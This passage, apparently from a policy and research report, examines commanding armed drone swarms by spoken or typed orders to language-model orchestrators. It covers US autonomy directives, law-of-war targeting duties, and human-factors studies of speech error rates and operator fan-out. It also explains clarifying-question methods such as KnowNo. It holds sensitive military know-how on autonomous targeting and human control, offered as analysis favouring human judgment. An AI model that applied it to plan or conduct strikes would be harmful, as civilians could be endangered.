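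Armed forces already restrict capable weapons through procedure. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission alone while an operator supervises. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision to engage. Tan concludes that a weapon's category depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. With conversational tasking, an operator could make that choice by accident during a battle. Tan also notes that the directive's categories have no clear place for AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action, which is much of what an orchestrator does.

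"Protect the convoy" could describe both a mission that is exempt from the directive's review process and one that probably isn't. The directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend vehicles with people aboard against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers, provided the defence is local and the targets are equipment, not people. This exemption makes sense for drones that intercept incoming missiles. It would be hard to apply to drones that fly up the valley and destroy a launcher that has not fired, and an operator who cannot intervene when the radio link drops is hardly supervising them.

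If the convoy's lorries were driverless, the exemption would be wider still. The clause on defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles covers supervised weapons that engage equipment, but does not require a local defence or a time-critical attack. The order that leaves most to the system could therefore receive less senior scrutiny than a half-hour search for launchers. The general requirement for appropriate human judgment would still apply.

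These categories may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the update of the directive and calls for annual reviews. Tan wants the update to specify how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group, which would help anyone classifying an order like the one about the bridge.

### What the law counts as one attack

An order can make a weapon autonomous under US policy and still be lawful, because the law of war does not classify weapons by autonomy. Its rules apply to attacks, which the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Protecting the convoy therefore falls under the same rules as hunting for launchers. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

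The treaty's definition does not settle where one attack ends and the next begins. An order to destroy any launcher within 30 minutes might begin a single half-hour attack, or the drones might begin a new attack each time they fire. The difference affects proportionality, the weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage.

Suppose three launchers stand in open ground and a fourth stands beside a house where five people live. The commander weighs five expected deaths against destroying all four launchers if the whole mission counts as one attack, but against destroying only the fourth if each strike counts as a separate attack. The strike beside the house is therefore easier to justify when the mission counts as one attack.

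That view has some support. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that the anticipated advantage means the advantage of the attack "considered as a whole", and other states made similar statements. But that reading suits a planned operation, such as strikes on several bridges to cut one supply route, better than a search whose targets nobody knows yet. The protocol also forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a village as a single objective. Whichever view a commander takes, the duty to minimise civilian harm still requires asking whether the drones could wait until the fourth launcher drives away from the house. Judging each strike separately is safer, because the people nearby are different each time.

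The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives, and they must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. When giving a goal-level order, an operator can do more to meet some of these duties than others.

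Distinction is the easiest rule to judge in advance. An enemy rocket launcher is a military objective by its nature, so an operator can decide beforehand that launchers are lawful targets. The operator also needs evidence that the software can tell a launcher from a lorry, and testers can supply it. But a surrendering crew is protected, and the operator cannot know beforehand whether the drones will meet one.

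Proportionality depends on who is near each launcher when the weapon hits. An operator could judge this half an hour ahead if the far end of the valley is empty and the roads into it are closed. Near the village, people move about, so a judgment made 25 minutes earlier may no longer hold.

Stopping an attack is harder still, because a person has to learn of the problem while there is time to act. Without radio contact, the operator can learn nothing new, so the drones need preset conditions for breaking off the attack. Software that detects a bus and holds fire would achieve the rule's purpose, but the treaty places the duty on people, who can rely on the software only if tests have given them good reason to expect it to hold fire.

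An operator who gives the order "stop the rocket fire" or "protect the convoy" cannot even complete the judgment about distinction, because it depends on facts that do not exist yet. A bridge is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian who spots for the rocket crews loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Someone has to decide whether these conditions are met once the facts exist.

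### Limits on area, time, type and number

Commanders can make an early judgment more reliable by limiting what the weapon may do afterwards. A shorter mission, for example, leaves less time for the situation to change. Suppose six civilian lorries an hour enter the valley, and the recognition software mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher. In half an hour three lorries arrive, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 3 percent. In four hours 24 arrive, and the chance is about 21 percent. This assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the software always misidentifies one common model, every lorry of that model is at risk, and a time limit helps much less.

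A limit on area can keep the drones away from the village. Limiting the target type to rocket launchers, rather than "military vehicles", reduces the number of civilian objects that resemble a target. A limit on the number of strikes caps the harm. If four launchers were reported, the operator could allow four strikes, and the other drones could not attack even if the software began to misidentify many objects as launchers. The cap would not ensure that the four strikes hit the right vehicles. If two of them destroyed farm lorries, two launchers would survive, and the operator would be under pressure to raise the limit.

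Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* makes a good case that commanders exercise real control this way, and that limits set in planning can matter more than a last-minute intervention. It concedes that commanders rarely know everything about how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change. The protection these limits give also depends on policy. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) says the directive secures geographic limits and the ability to terminate, among other things, and worries that revising it hurriedly could curtail human judgment.

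A limit can create a new danger. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, describes an imaginary strike in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. An AI-enabled Reaper drone finds enemy forces driving through a remote area, where a planner has authorised it to strike. It predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and asks the operator for approval. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The strike stayed outside the residential area, but the approaching boundary may have caused the hurry.

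Limits can therefore replace a judgment about each strike only where the commander has good reason to believe that the area contains targets and almost nobody else. That might be true of open sea, or of the empty end of the valley for half an hour. Such limits are hard to apply to the order to protect the convoy, because the protected area moves with the lorries, possibly through the village.

### Orders to people and orders to machines

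Supporters of goal-level orders can reply that commanders have always given them to people. Armies call this mission command: the commander states the purpose and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. Plans often fail on contact with the enemy, so rigid instructions can be dangerous too. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. The argument for giving machines the same freedom has four steps:

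1. A commander may tell a lieutenant to stop the rocket fire from a valley and leave the choice of targets to the lieutenant.
2. The commander keeps control by choosing the goal, setting limits, knowing how the lieutenant's unit performs and answering for the result.
3. A commander can do all of this with a machine that testers have examined thoroughly.
4. A goal-level order to such a machine therefore leaves the commander in control as well.

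Few people would deny that a commander may give a lieutenant this order, but the argument is wrong about why human control survives it. A lieutenant who chooses the targets also decides upon an attack, and has a personal duty to verify the targets and to hold fire if the harm would be excessive. A person still controls the choice of targets, though at a lower rank. If software replaces the lieutenant, the commander may do exactly what they did before, yet nobody chooses the targets. The comparison shows only that the person who chooses the targets need not be the commander.

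A defender could answer that the lieutenant's contribution is replaceable. Part of it comes from having learned from the same manuals and exercises as the commander, so both understand many limits on "stop the rocket fire" that neither mentions. Developers can write the rules of engagement into a model's instructions, and testers can give it the same order a thousand times in simulation, which nobody can do with a lieutenant. Commanders might then have better data on how the machine interprets orders than they have ever had on a person. But the data apply only to situations similar to the simulated ones, and a software update can make them obsolete.

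The lieutenant's legal duty is harder to replace. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a superior's order does not excuse a soldier who carries out a manifestly unlawful act. Software has no such duty, and punishment does not deter it. Soldiers do commit crimes despite the law, sometimes out of fear or revenge, and a machine has neither motive. But besides deterring crime, the duty gives a second person a reason to examine the order independently, and when a machine takes the lieutenant's place, there is no second person to do so.

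A developer could program the software to block every strike within 500 metres of the village, and the block would hold however angry or frightened the people nearby were. In that respect it might protect the villagers better than a lieutenant's conscience. But the block covers only situations the developer foresaw, and anyone with access to the settings may be able to remove it. A lieutenant can object to something nobody anticipated, such as a funeral gathering beside a launcher. A language model might also detect the funeral, but a commander should not count on this without testing it first.

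Devitt supports giving autonomous weapons their instructions in advance, but thinks these should not resemble orders to people, who need room to interpret an order and get the job done. Devitt expects that orders to machines would probably be more analytical and spell out many more options, with the conditions for each. That is a reason to be wary of conversational tasking when it is most appealing, which is when a short sentence seems enough for a weapon because it would be enough for a lieutenant.

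### Judgment before the mission

People cannot think carefully at the speed of some weapons, or stay attentive through very slow missions, so Devitt proposes that they do their thinking beforehand. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The military version, an "advance control directive", would record what an autonomous system may do while people cannot intervene.

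To prepare one, a commander would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast missions and speed up slow ones so people could follow each decision. The document would describe the system and the conditions it can work in, the missions and actions the commander permits, the commander's attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. After a break in communications, the system would give the commander a record of what it had done. This is a serious answer to the problem of judging a strike in the valley, where the radio link drops out and nobody can watch.

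Devitt admits that the medical version often disappoints. Patients' conditions change quickly, conversations are rarely detailed enough to cover what actually happens, and much evidence shows that the documents fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A battle is unlikely to be more predictable than an illness. Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited so that they cannot go back on the agreement or depart from the actions the agreement authorises.

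This reply is weaker when the orchestrator uses a language model, because the model's plans can vary from run to run. A commander cannot assume that a plan seen in rehearsal will be used over the valley. Conventional software would have to block any plan that went beyond the permitted actions.

Devitt also compares the commander with a patient who gives consent. A commander who saw only part of the facts has not really exercised judgment, just as a patient who received misleading or insufficient information has not validly agreed to a treatment. By this standard, a sentence spoken over the radio cannot replace an advance directive. An operator could still use one to choose among options that a directive already contains. If the commander and lawyers had rehearsed half-hour searches for launchers in the empty end of the valley, the operator could order one in a few words and rely on judgment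 already exercised. Rehearsing "stop the rocket fire" is much harder, because nobody can list every target the system might select.

### Judgment shared among many people

Other writers look for human judgment throughout a weapon's life. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that control in military practice is distributed across the targeting process, so the person who releases the weapon holds only part of it. Trabucco divides the life of an autonomous weapon into design, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement. Engineers set the boundaries of its behaviour, planners decide whether to use it in a particular place, and operators supervise it. The *Embedded Human Judgment* article adds that operators in some ways have the least control, since they may be tired, overloaded or unable to keep up.

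This is a fair description of how armed forces work, and it corrects a habit of blaming or trusting only the last person in the chain. Early decisions can also matter more than later ones. A planner who keeps armed drones out of the valley on market day may protect more villagers than an operator with a stop button.

Early decisions concern types of situation. An engineer decides what features make a vehicle look like a launcher, but makes no judgment about the vehicle beside the house. Adding more people at that stage does not produce one. Trabucco does not suggest that all the stages together amount to meaningful control.

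*Embedded Human Judgment* recommends that armed forces specify who exercises judgment, where and when. Congress may ask for something similar. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, completed on 10 June, would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection and would write the Pentagon's review process into law.

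Anyone judging a mission can apply the same idea by listing each decision and who made it. For "destroy any launcher in the valley within 30 minutes", the engineers decided what looks like a launcher, a planner drew the boundary around the valley, and the operator set the time limit. But no person decided to attack a particular vehicle at a particular moment, with particular people near it.

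## Giving orders to many vehicles by voice and text: the human-factors evidence

An operator who must choose each target in the valley needs time to look at what the drones have found, and giving orders to the eight drones takes some of that time. Supporters of spoken orders say they are quicker to give and leave the operator's eyes and hands free. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have been testing this claim for more than twenty years. Most of their participants sat at simulators with both hands free, and hardly any had to decide whether to attack something.

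### Speech against buttons and touchscreens

In 2003 Draper and colleagues, working for the US Air Force, compared spoken and manual data entry while participants also steered a simulated drone by hand. Speech interfered less with the steering, according to *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles* (Baber, Morin and colleagues, 2011). This is not surprising, since typing and steering both use the hands. *Commercial Speech Recognition Technology in the Military Domain* (Williamson, Draper and Calhoun, 2005) also reported a clear benefit from speech at a simulated drone control station.

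Operators did worse when speech replaced manual control altogether. Baber and colleagues gave two simulated vehicles to students who had never operated a drone. The students turned the vehicles' cameras to find numbered cubes, classified each number as odd or even, and responded to system warnings. They responded to warnings most slowly with only speech and fastest with both speech and a gamepad. They always did the combined condition last, so practice may explain part of its advantage. When the students could choose, 13 of 17 steered the cameras with the gamepad, which suits spatial tasks, and classified the cubes by voice, which suits naming.

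Levulis, DeLucia and Kim (2018), in *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load*, tested a task closer to a military mission. Their 18 participants supervised two simulated helicopters and three drones on the way to a landing zone while classifying photographs, watching for instrument warnings and answering the radio. With voice alone, they did worse on every task than with a touchscreen or with both, and they reported more workload and less awareness of the situation. They also had to speak to answer the radio, as operators often would in combat.

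The evidence is better for information that operators hear. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003), 24 pilots flew one or two simulated drones. They performed better when they heard some of the information instead of seeing it on the crowded screen. This supports spoken alerts, but the pilots were not giving spoken orders.

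These experiments may underrate speech for a soldier on foot, who is holding a rifle and has no gamepad. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Exceeding Expectations*, the Air Force adviser David Darkow said that voice commands cut some data entry for air strikes from 15 minutes to about 90 seconds and let troops keep their heads up. This is an official's claim about a project, not an experimental result, but the mechanism is plausible. An operator who can redirect a drone without putting down a weapon will probably do it sooner, and control sometimes requires that speed.

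Giving orders by voice lets the soldier watch the nearby treeline instead of a screen, but the launcher and the houses beside it appear only in the drone's video. Voice orders can therefore be faster and keep the soldier safer without anyone looking more carefully at the target.

### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people direct automation through "delegation interfaces", which work like calling plays in sports. A team can carry out a complicated move when someone calls its name because the players have rehearsed it. Similarly, the operator calls a prepared "play" and adds as much detail as the situation needs. An operator in a hurry might specify only "air surveillance" and a place, and let the software pick the vehicle and the route.

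The Air Force Research Laboratory built plays into IMPACT, a prototype control station for defending a military base. In one experiment, eight people with military experience trained for a full day and then directed 12 simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. They could call 25 plays by mouse, touch or speech. They performed better on several measures than with a station that had no plays.

The plays worked, but the operators called only three of the 388 by voice. The speech software got about 23 percent of words wrong even when the operators phrased their commands as it expected, while the mouse was reliable. Two operators called a play aloud but turned to other plays before confirming it, so the spoken calls took 14 minutes on average to complete. Over the valley, an operator might spend those minutes believing a drone was on its way.

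The same operators did use speech for most of their questions to the system, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest. They apparently found talking more useful for learning about their vehicles than for directing them. Speech recognition has improved since then, so operators might now give more of their orders by voice.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried prepared tactics with larger groups of vehicles in its OFFSET programme. One team's operator could use voice commands, a virtual-reality map and the prepared tactics together, so those trials cannot show how much speech contributed.

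Plays also suit language models. In *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*, a paper from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, De Cubber and Doroftei (2026) propose that an order in ordinary language should only be able to start tasks from a preset list. The operator would see how the system had interpreted the order and what it planned to do. They have not yet tested the design with operators. It would have a legal advantage, because commanders and lawyers could examine each play before the mission. But if the list has no play for "wait until the family has left", the operator would have to choose the closest one available, as with a button interface, even though the system accepts whole sentences.

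### Noise, accents and stress

Recent software still misinterprets many spoken orders. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) generated spoken drone commands in 11 accents and ran them through a speech recogniser, with and without background noise. A small language model then turned each transcript into an action and the name of a drone or team. At best, the system got both right for 70 percent of the clean recordings and 63 percent of the noisy ones.

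Real operators might do better than this. The researchers deliberately left the drone's name out of some orders to imitate an overloaded operator, and a few of the artificial voices were hard even for people to understand. But the test did not include speech from people who were frightened or out of breath. Stress makes people speak faster and at a higher pitch, and speech software that performs well in an office may do much worse near gunfire.

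Many of the errors came from ordinary words. The recogniser wrote "too" for "two" and "read" for "red", and once turned "Drone four, zoom" into "Drone person". It recognised longer, more distinctive words better in noise, so it almost always got "altitude" right but often got "zoom" wrong. Armed forces could apply this when naming drones and commands, much as they already use a phonetic alphabet.

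Ameri and colleagues improved the results by telling the language model to look for words that sound like valid commands. It could then recover "show feed" from "Sophie". In noise, this raised the share of fully correct orders from 42 to 63 percent. This step is a concern for weapons because it turns unclear speech into an instruction that looks equally clear whether the guess is right or wrong. The system lowers its confidence score after each correction, but the designers chose the minimum reduction.

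Accuracy also depended on the speaker. Before the correction, the system did well with American and Canadian voices but classified only 60.5 percent of orders correctly for a man with an Indian accent. If an armed force tests a system with one group of speakers and issues it to everyone, some operators will have less control than others over the same drones.

A command can be ambiguous even when it is transcribed perfectly. The model confused "abort", which sends a drone home or makes it land, with "suspend", which makes it hover. "Stop what you are doing" could reasonably mean either.

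Typing occupies the hands and eyes that speech was meant to free, but it avoids speech-recognition errors and can be faster. In *Experimental Comparisons of Data Entry by Automatic Speech Recognition, Keyboard, and Mouse*, Mitchard and Winkles compared ways of composing military messages for Australia's defence research organisation. They found that for short phrases, speech was competitive only for people who type fewer than 45 words a minute. An operator at a desk may therefore have little reason to command drones by voice.

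### What a map shows

An operator who uses speech has to remember more. Users of older systems had to learn a fixed vocabulary, and some of IMPACT's operators said they did not know it well enough. A language model accepts many phrasings, so its users have much less vocabulary to learn. But they still have to remember which drone is number four, where it is, and what it was last told to do, all of which a map would show them.

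If a system describes each of eight drones in 15 words, the full report takes 48 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute. A drone flying at 60 km/h covers 800 metres in that time, so the first part of the report is out of date before the last part begins. On a map, the operator can see all eight positions at a glance and notice that two drones are heading for the same vehicle, which a spoken report might never mention.

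A map is also better for giving certain orders. An operator can draw a line around the houses of a village in a few seconds instead of describing its edge in several sentences, and the line settles where the boundary is. *Multi-modal interaction for UAS control* (Taylor, Purman and colleagues, 2015) describes an interface that lets an operator draw on a map while speaking.

*Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) proposes an untested design, borrowed from strategy video games, in which the operator selects drones on a map and then states the task in ordinary language. There is some reason to expect this to help, because in the noise test Ameri and colleagues' system identified the action correctly in 85 percent of orders but the drone in only 70 percent. An operator with a screen and a free hand could avoid most errors in identifying the drone by tapping it.

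### How many vehicles can one operator direct?

Robotics researchers estimate the number of vehicles that one person can handle with a quantity called fan-out:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before moving on. Suppose a drone can search by itself for 120 seconds and giving it an order through menus takes 20. After giving one drone its order, the operator can deal with six others before the first needs attention again, so one operator can handle seven drones.

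If a spoken order takes only 8 seconds, the same formula gives 16 drones. But if the system mishears one order in ten and each correction takes 30 seconds, the average order takes 3 seconds longer and the number falls to about 12.

| How the operator gives orders | Average interaction time | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Menus | 20 s | 7 |
| Speech, no mistakes | 8 s | 16 |
| Speech, 10 percent misheard | 11 s | about 12 |
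| Speech, 37 percent misheard | 19 s | about 7 |
| Speech, no mistakes, with a 9 s wait for a plan | 17 s | about 8 |

Speech would be no better than menus at the 37 percent error rate of the noisy recordings. A slow language model can have nearly the same effect. The planning model that Nazzari and colleagues tested had a 9-second delay, so an operator who waited to see each plan could direct about eight drones, not counting the time needed to read the plans.

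The formula is seriously flawed as a measure of control because a mistake takes up the operator's time only if the operator notices it. An operator who never checks whether the system understood will appear able to direct 16 drones, no matter how many of them are doing the wrong thing.

A larger number also means less attention for each vehicle. In an hour, a fully occupied operator can give each drone about eight and a half minutes if there are seven, but less than four if there are 16. Some of the time spent in menus goes on clicking, so the loss of thinking time is smaller than the difference between these figures. The operator over the valley could instead use speech and keep to eight drones. Orders would then take up only half of the available time, leaving the other half for watching video and considering targets.

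Giving orders by speech can therefore improve commanders' judgment if they use the time it saves to weigh their decisions, but the shortage of pilots puts them under pressure to use that time to control more drones.

Neglect time also shrinks when the stakes rise. If a drone near the village needs a look every 30 seconds, the formula gives fewer than five drones even with flawless speech. This is close to what experiments have found. Baber and colleagues cite a review by Mary Cummings and others, in which studies converged on four or five vehicles when the operator both controls them and makes the decisions. Krishnan and Ting write that small units in sustained operations typically assign one operator to each drone. The formula also assumes that drones take turns. If three drones find possible launchers at the same moment, two have to wait or act without the operator.

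Some experiments report far more vehicles per operator by grouping the vehicles. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), one operator supervised 800 simulated drones in four collectives of 200 and influenced each collective's choice of destination. That is a reasonable way to move drones, but it is not evidence that one person could judge 800 attacks.

The number of drones can also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), operators' workload stayed the same or fell slightly after small increases in swarm size, and stayed the same or rose after small decreases, as if the earlier workload had carried over. The effects were modest, but they suggest that an operator who has just lost two drones may have less attention to spare than we would expect from the number remaining.

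### User studies with language models

The most detailed recent study, *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested a system for directing rescue robots. The system combines a language model with formal rules about the order of tasks and software that assigns work to robots. Eighteen volunteers, only three of whom had relevant professional expertise, used it to respond to simulated emergencies at a chemical plant. Among the other fifteen, average planning time fell from 101 to 48 seconds with the system, and the quality of plans improved.

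The study compared the system with fully manual planning, so the rules, the scheduling software and the visual interface may account for as much of the benefit as the language model. The effect on stress is also unclear, because the abstract reports a 49 percent reduction in physiological stress, while the results section attributes that figure to a workload questionnaire and reports a reduction in stress of about 11 percent.

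Directing a large group was still hard work. In an 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, the operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds. In a trial with real equipment, three operators shared eight robots.

The most useful findings about control concern when people stepped in. Removing human verification cut the rated quality of the plans from 9.8 to 5.9. Yet the non-experts, who were the least able to recognise a bad plan, used the interactive features less than a third as often as the experts did, which the researchers attributed to unfamiliarity with the field. Chen and colleagues count a 77 percent drop in interventions as a success, and for firefighting robots it may be. With armed drones, the same drop could mean that the system made fewer mistakes or that the operator caught fewer of them.

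Other studies mostly measure whether people find these systems easy to use. For *DiffusionCinema* (2026), ten people, three of whom had never flown a drone, filmed with a single drone, once using a remote controller and once by writing a description of the shot. They rated their workload at 58.1 with the controller and 21.6 with the written prompt. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) reports high user satisfaction from a preliminary evaluation of a system that takes typed or spoken orders for robot swarms. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants rated their mental demand, effort and frustration from 1 to 5, with and without an AI assistant.

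These usability results come from people who were not trained weapon operators. A low workload score is welcome, but operators could report one either because they have the mission under control or because they have stopped following it.

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality map for directing 5, 10 or 15 drones, uses a more revealing method. The experimenters freeze the mission, hide the display and question the participants about the situation. This would also work for a conversational system. Unlike a satisfaction survey, it would reveal when an operator who feels relaxed has lost track of something important, such as which drone is nearest the village.

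### How much of its reasoning a system should show

An operator can follow a mission more easily if the system explains itself. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a model of "agent transparency" that sets out what an explanation should contain. Devitt discusses the model as a way to support military operators. It builds on the three parts of situation awareness. The system shows what it is doing and plans to do, then its reasons, then the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is. For example, it might report that drone four is moving to the village end to replace a drone that crashed, and will probably lose its radio link on arrival.

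Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues later tested the model with people who managed several vehicles. A software agent recommended one of two plans, and sometimes it recommended the worse one. Participants made better choices when the display showed more of the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, and their workload and response time did not increase. This result is encouraging because rejecting a bad recommendation is close to what an operator must do before a strike.

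*Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021), however, found no substantial difference in performance between several ways of showing information to teams who controlled robots together. The participants improved with practice, which makes small differences hard to detect. They preferred the display that combined all the information, although they also found it the most complex. Their preference is a reason to offer that display, but it does not show that the display helped them make decisions.

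Both experiments used screens, where an operator can glance at an explanation or skip it. A spoken explanation takes the same time whether or not the operator needs it. Twenty words take about 8 seconds to say, as long as the spoken order in the fan-out example. If the operator listened to an explanation after every order, the number of drones the operator could control would fall from 16 to about eight.

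## Asking before acting: when the system should question the operator

The system asks a clarifying question before acting when an order has more than one reasonable reading. Unlike a routine explanation, the question takes up the operator's time only when there is something to settle. Suppose the operator orders a strike on "the launcher by the bridge" when two launchers stand there. One question could keep the drones from destroying the wrong one. But the system first has to notice that both launchers fit the description, and then decide whether the difference justifies an interruption.

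### How speakers know they have understood each other

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain that two speakers rely on common ground, which is what they both know and know that they share. They add to it in two phases: one person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, he did not succeed in asking his question until she had cleared up what he meant.

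They also distinguish recognizing the words correctly from understanding what the speaker meant. A perfect transcript on the operator's screen is evidence that the software recognized the words, but it doesn't indicate which launcher a drone will fly to.

In conversation, people stop checking when both speaker and listener believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", so they are stricter about a telephone number than about gossip. Two people can disagree about what is enough, as when a father keeps checking that his five-year-old has understood an instruction after the child is satisfied. Similarly, an orchestrator can turn a vague order into a workable plan and go ahead while the operator still needs to know which vehicle the drones will destroy. Designers therefore have to base the software's standard for sufficient understanding on what the operator needs.

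People often agree on which object they mean before saying what to do with it. Clark and Brennan quote an expert who describes a pump part, waits for "okay", and only then explains where it goes. An operator could do the same by naming the launcher, waiting for the system to mark it on a map, and then ordering the strike. The map helps because the operator and the drone are kilometres apart, so the operator can't point to the launcher as people standing together could.

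This theory describes people, but a language model can reply "understood" whatever its plan contains. The operator learns more from a question, because it shows which interpretations of the command the software is considering.

### When a question is worth the delay

Nobody queries every word of an order, because answering takes time too. A simple rule is to ask when

probability of a wrong reading × harm from acting on it > cost of the delay

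Suppose a wrong strike would do 1,000 units of harm and the delay from questioning the operator would do 20. The break-even probability of a wrong strike is 20 / 1,000, or 2 percent.

| Chance of a wrong reading | Expected harm from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 20 | Ask |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | Ask |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | Act |

The rule is only as good as the estimate of the probability of error. If the model puts that probability at 1 percent when it is really 5 percent, the system acts without asking and accepts an expected harm of 50 to avoid a delay whose harm is only 20. Nothing alerts the operator to the mistake, because the system never asks the question.

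The operator's answer may also be wrong. If answers correct only half of the misreadings, a question prevents only half of the expected harm, and the break-even probability rises to 4 percent. Asking takes time, and too many prompts make operators less attentive to later ones. The rule covers only misreadings, so it does not prompt a question when an order is clear but mistaken.

### The objection to pricing lives

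Someone has to choose the numbers 1,000 and 20. Many people would object that no number of minutes is worth a civilian's life, and that a developer who sets an exchange rate between them has made a moral decision that neither the commander nor the villagers will ever see. The legal duty to verify targets gives this objection some support, since attackers must still make a feasible check even when the formula puts a higher value on avoiding the delay.

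A defender of the rule can correctly reply that every system that sometimes acts without asking accepts some risk to civilians, whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that delay can also kill people if the launchers are firing at a town. These are good reasons to make the trade-off public, but they don't show that software should recalculate it for every strike.

The alternative is a fixed list of matters that always require a question, however confident the model is. For the valley, the list might include these:

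- More than one object fits the operator's description of the target.
- The system cannot establish whether people are near the target.
- The edge of a protected area is unclear.
- The proposed strike goes beyond the target type, area or time in the order.

Lawyers can read such a list before the mission, and testers can stage each case to see whether the system asks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for software agents in general. Their checkpoint blocks an action if the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority, and then requires a question, a further check or a handover.

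Like other preset limits, a list covers only what its writers foresaw, and the software still has to detect that an item applies. If the recognition software misses the people beside a launcher, the system will not question the operator. The list would also become unworkable if it covered every choice the orchestrator makes. A reasonable compromise is to use the list for decisions about force and the formula for choices such as which drone searches which end of the valley.

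### KnowNo, a method with a statistical guarantee

KnowNo, a method from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, replaces the model's own view of when it is sure enough with a threshold based on its record. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed it for robots that take orders in ordinary language. The user chooses a success rate, such as 85 percent. KnowNo then uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. It works as follows:

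1. For each situation, the language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score, and the scores add up to 1.
3. Before the robot goes to work, people label the correct option in a set of example situations. Ren and colleagues used 400. Each example gets an error score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option.
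4. The software sorts the error scores from lowest to highest. For 85 percent success, it takes the score in position 341, which is 0.85 × 401, rounded up.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus that score. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the error score in position 341 is 0.7, so the cut-off is 0.3. For "strike the launcher by the bridge", the model gives 0.55 to the launcher on the north bank, 0.35 to the one on the south bank and 0.10 to everything else. Both launchers pass the cut-off, so the system asks the operator which one they mean. If the model instead gave the launchers 0.85 and 0.08, only the north-bank launcher would pass, and the system would act.

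The guarantee comes from how the error scores rank. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places among theirs. The correct option therefore passes the cut-off at least 341 times in 401, or 85 percent of the time. The robot can fail only when the correct option does not pass, because it acts on an option that passes alone and a person chooses when several pass.

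This holds even if the model's confidence is unreliable. A weak model gives low scores to correct options, which lowers the cut-off, so more options pass and the system asks more questions. In tests on kitchen tasks, KnowNo planned correctly in 87 percent of cases with either of two models, but it needed help in 86 percent of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67 percent with a version of Google's PaLM 2.

Ren and colleagues made the method more practical in two ways. Because any 400 examples may be unrepresentative by chance, they tightened the cut-off until the guarantee held with 99 percent probability for the set they had. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the step where the model's confidence in the correct action was lowest, so that the guarantee covered the whole sequence.

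In one trial, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which it only partly knew. The target was to plan correctly in 75 percent of runs. Over 50 runs, the robot did so in 76 percent and finished the task in 74 percent, compared with 38 percent when it never asked. It asked at 58 percent of steps, while a simpler method with the same planning success asked at 72 percent. In a kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85 percent planned correctly 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

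These results are good for a kitchen task but would be worrying for a weapon. The sorting robot needed help at least once in 92 percent of runs and still failed in about a quarter of them. With a higher target, the robot would fail less often but ask more questions.

The guarantee is also an average over all situations. If one mission in twenty took place near the village, the system could misread all of those and still meet an 85 percent target, provided it did well elsewhere. A mission that the operator halts because no option is right counts the same in the percentage as a strike on the wrong vehicle. A commander would need separate figures for the dangerous cases.

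### When conditions change

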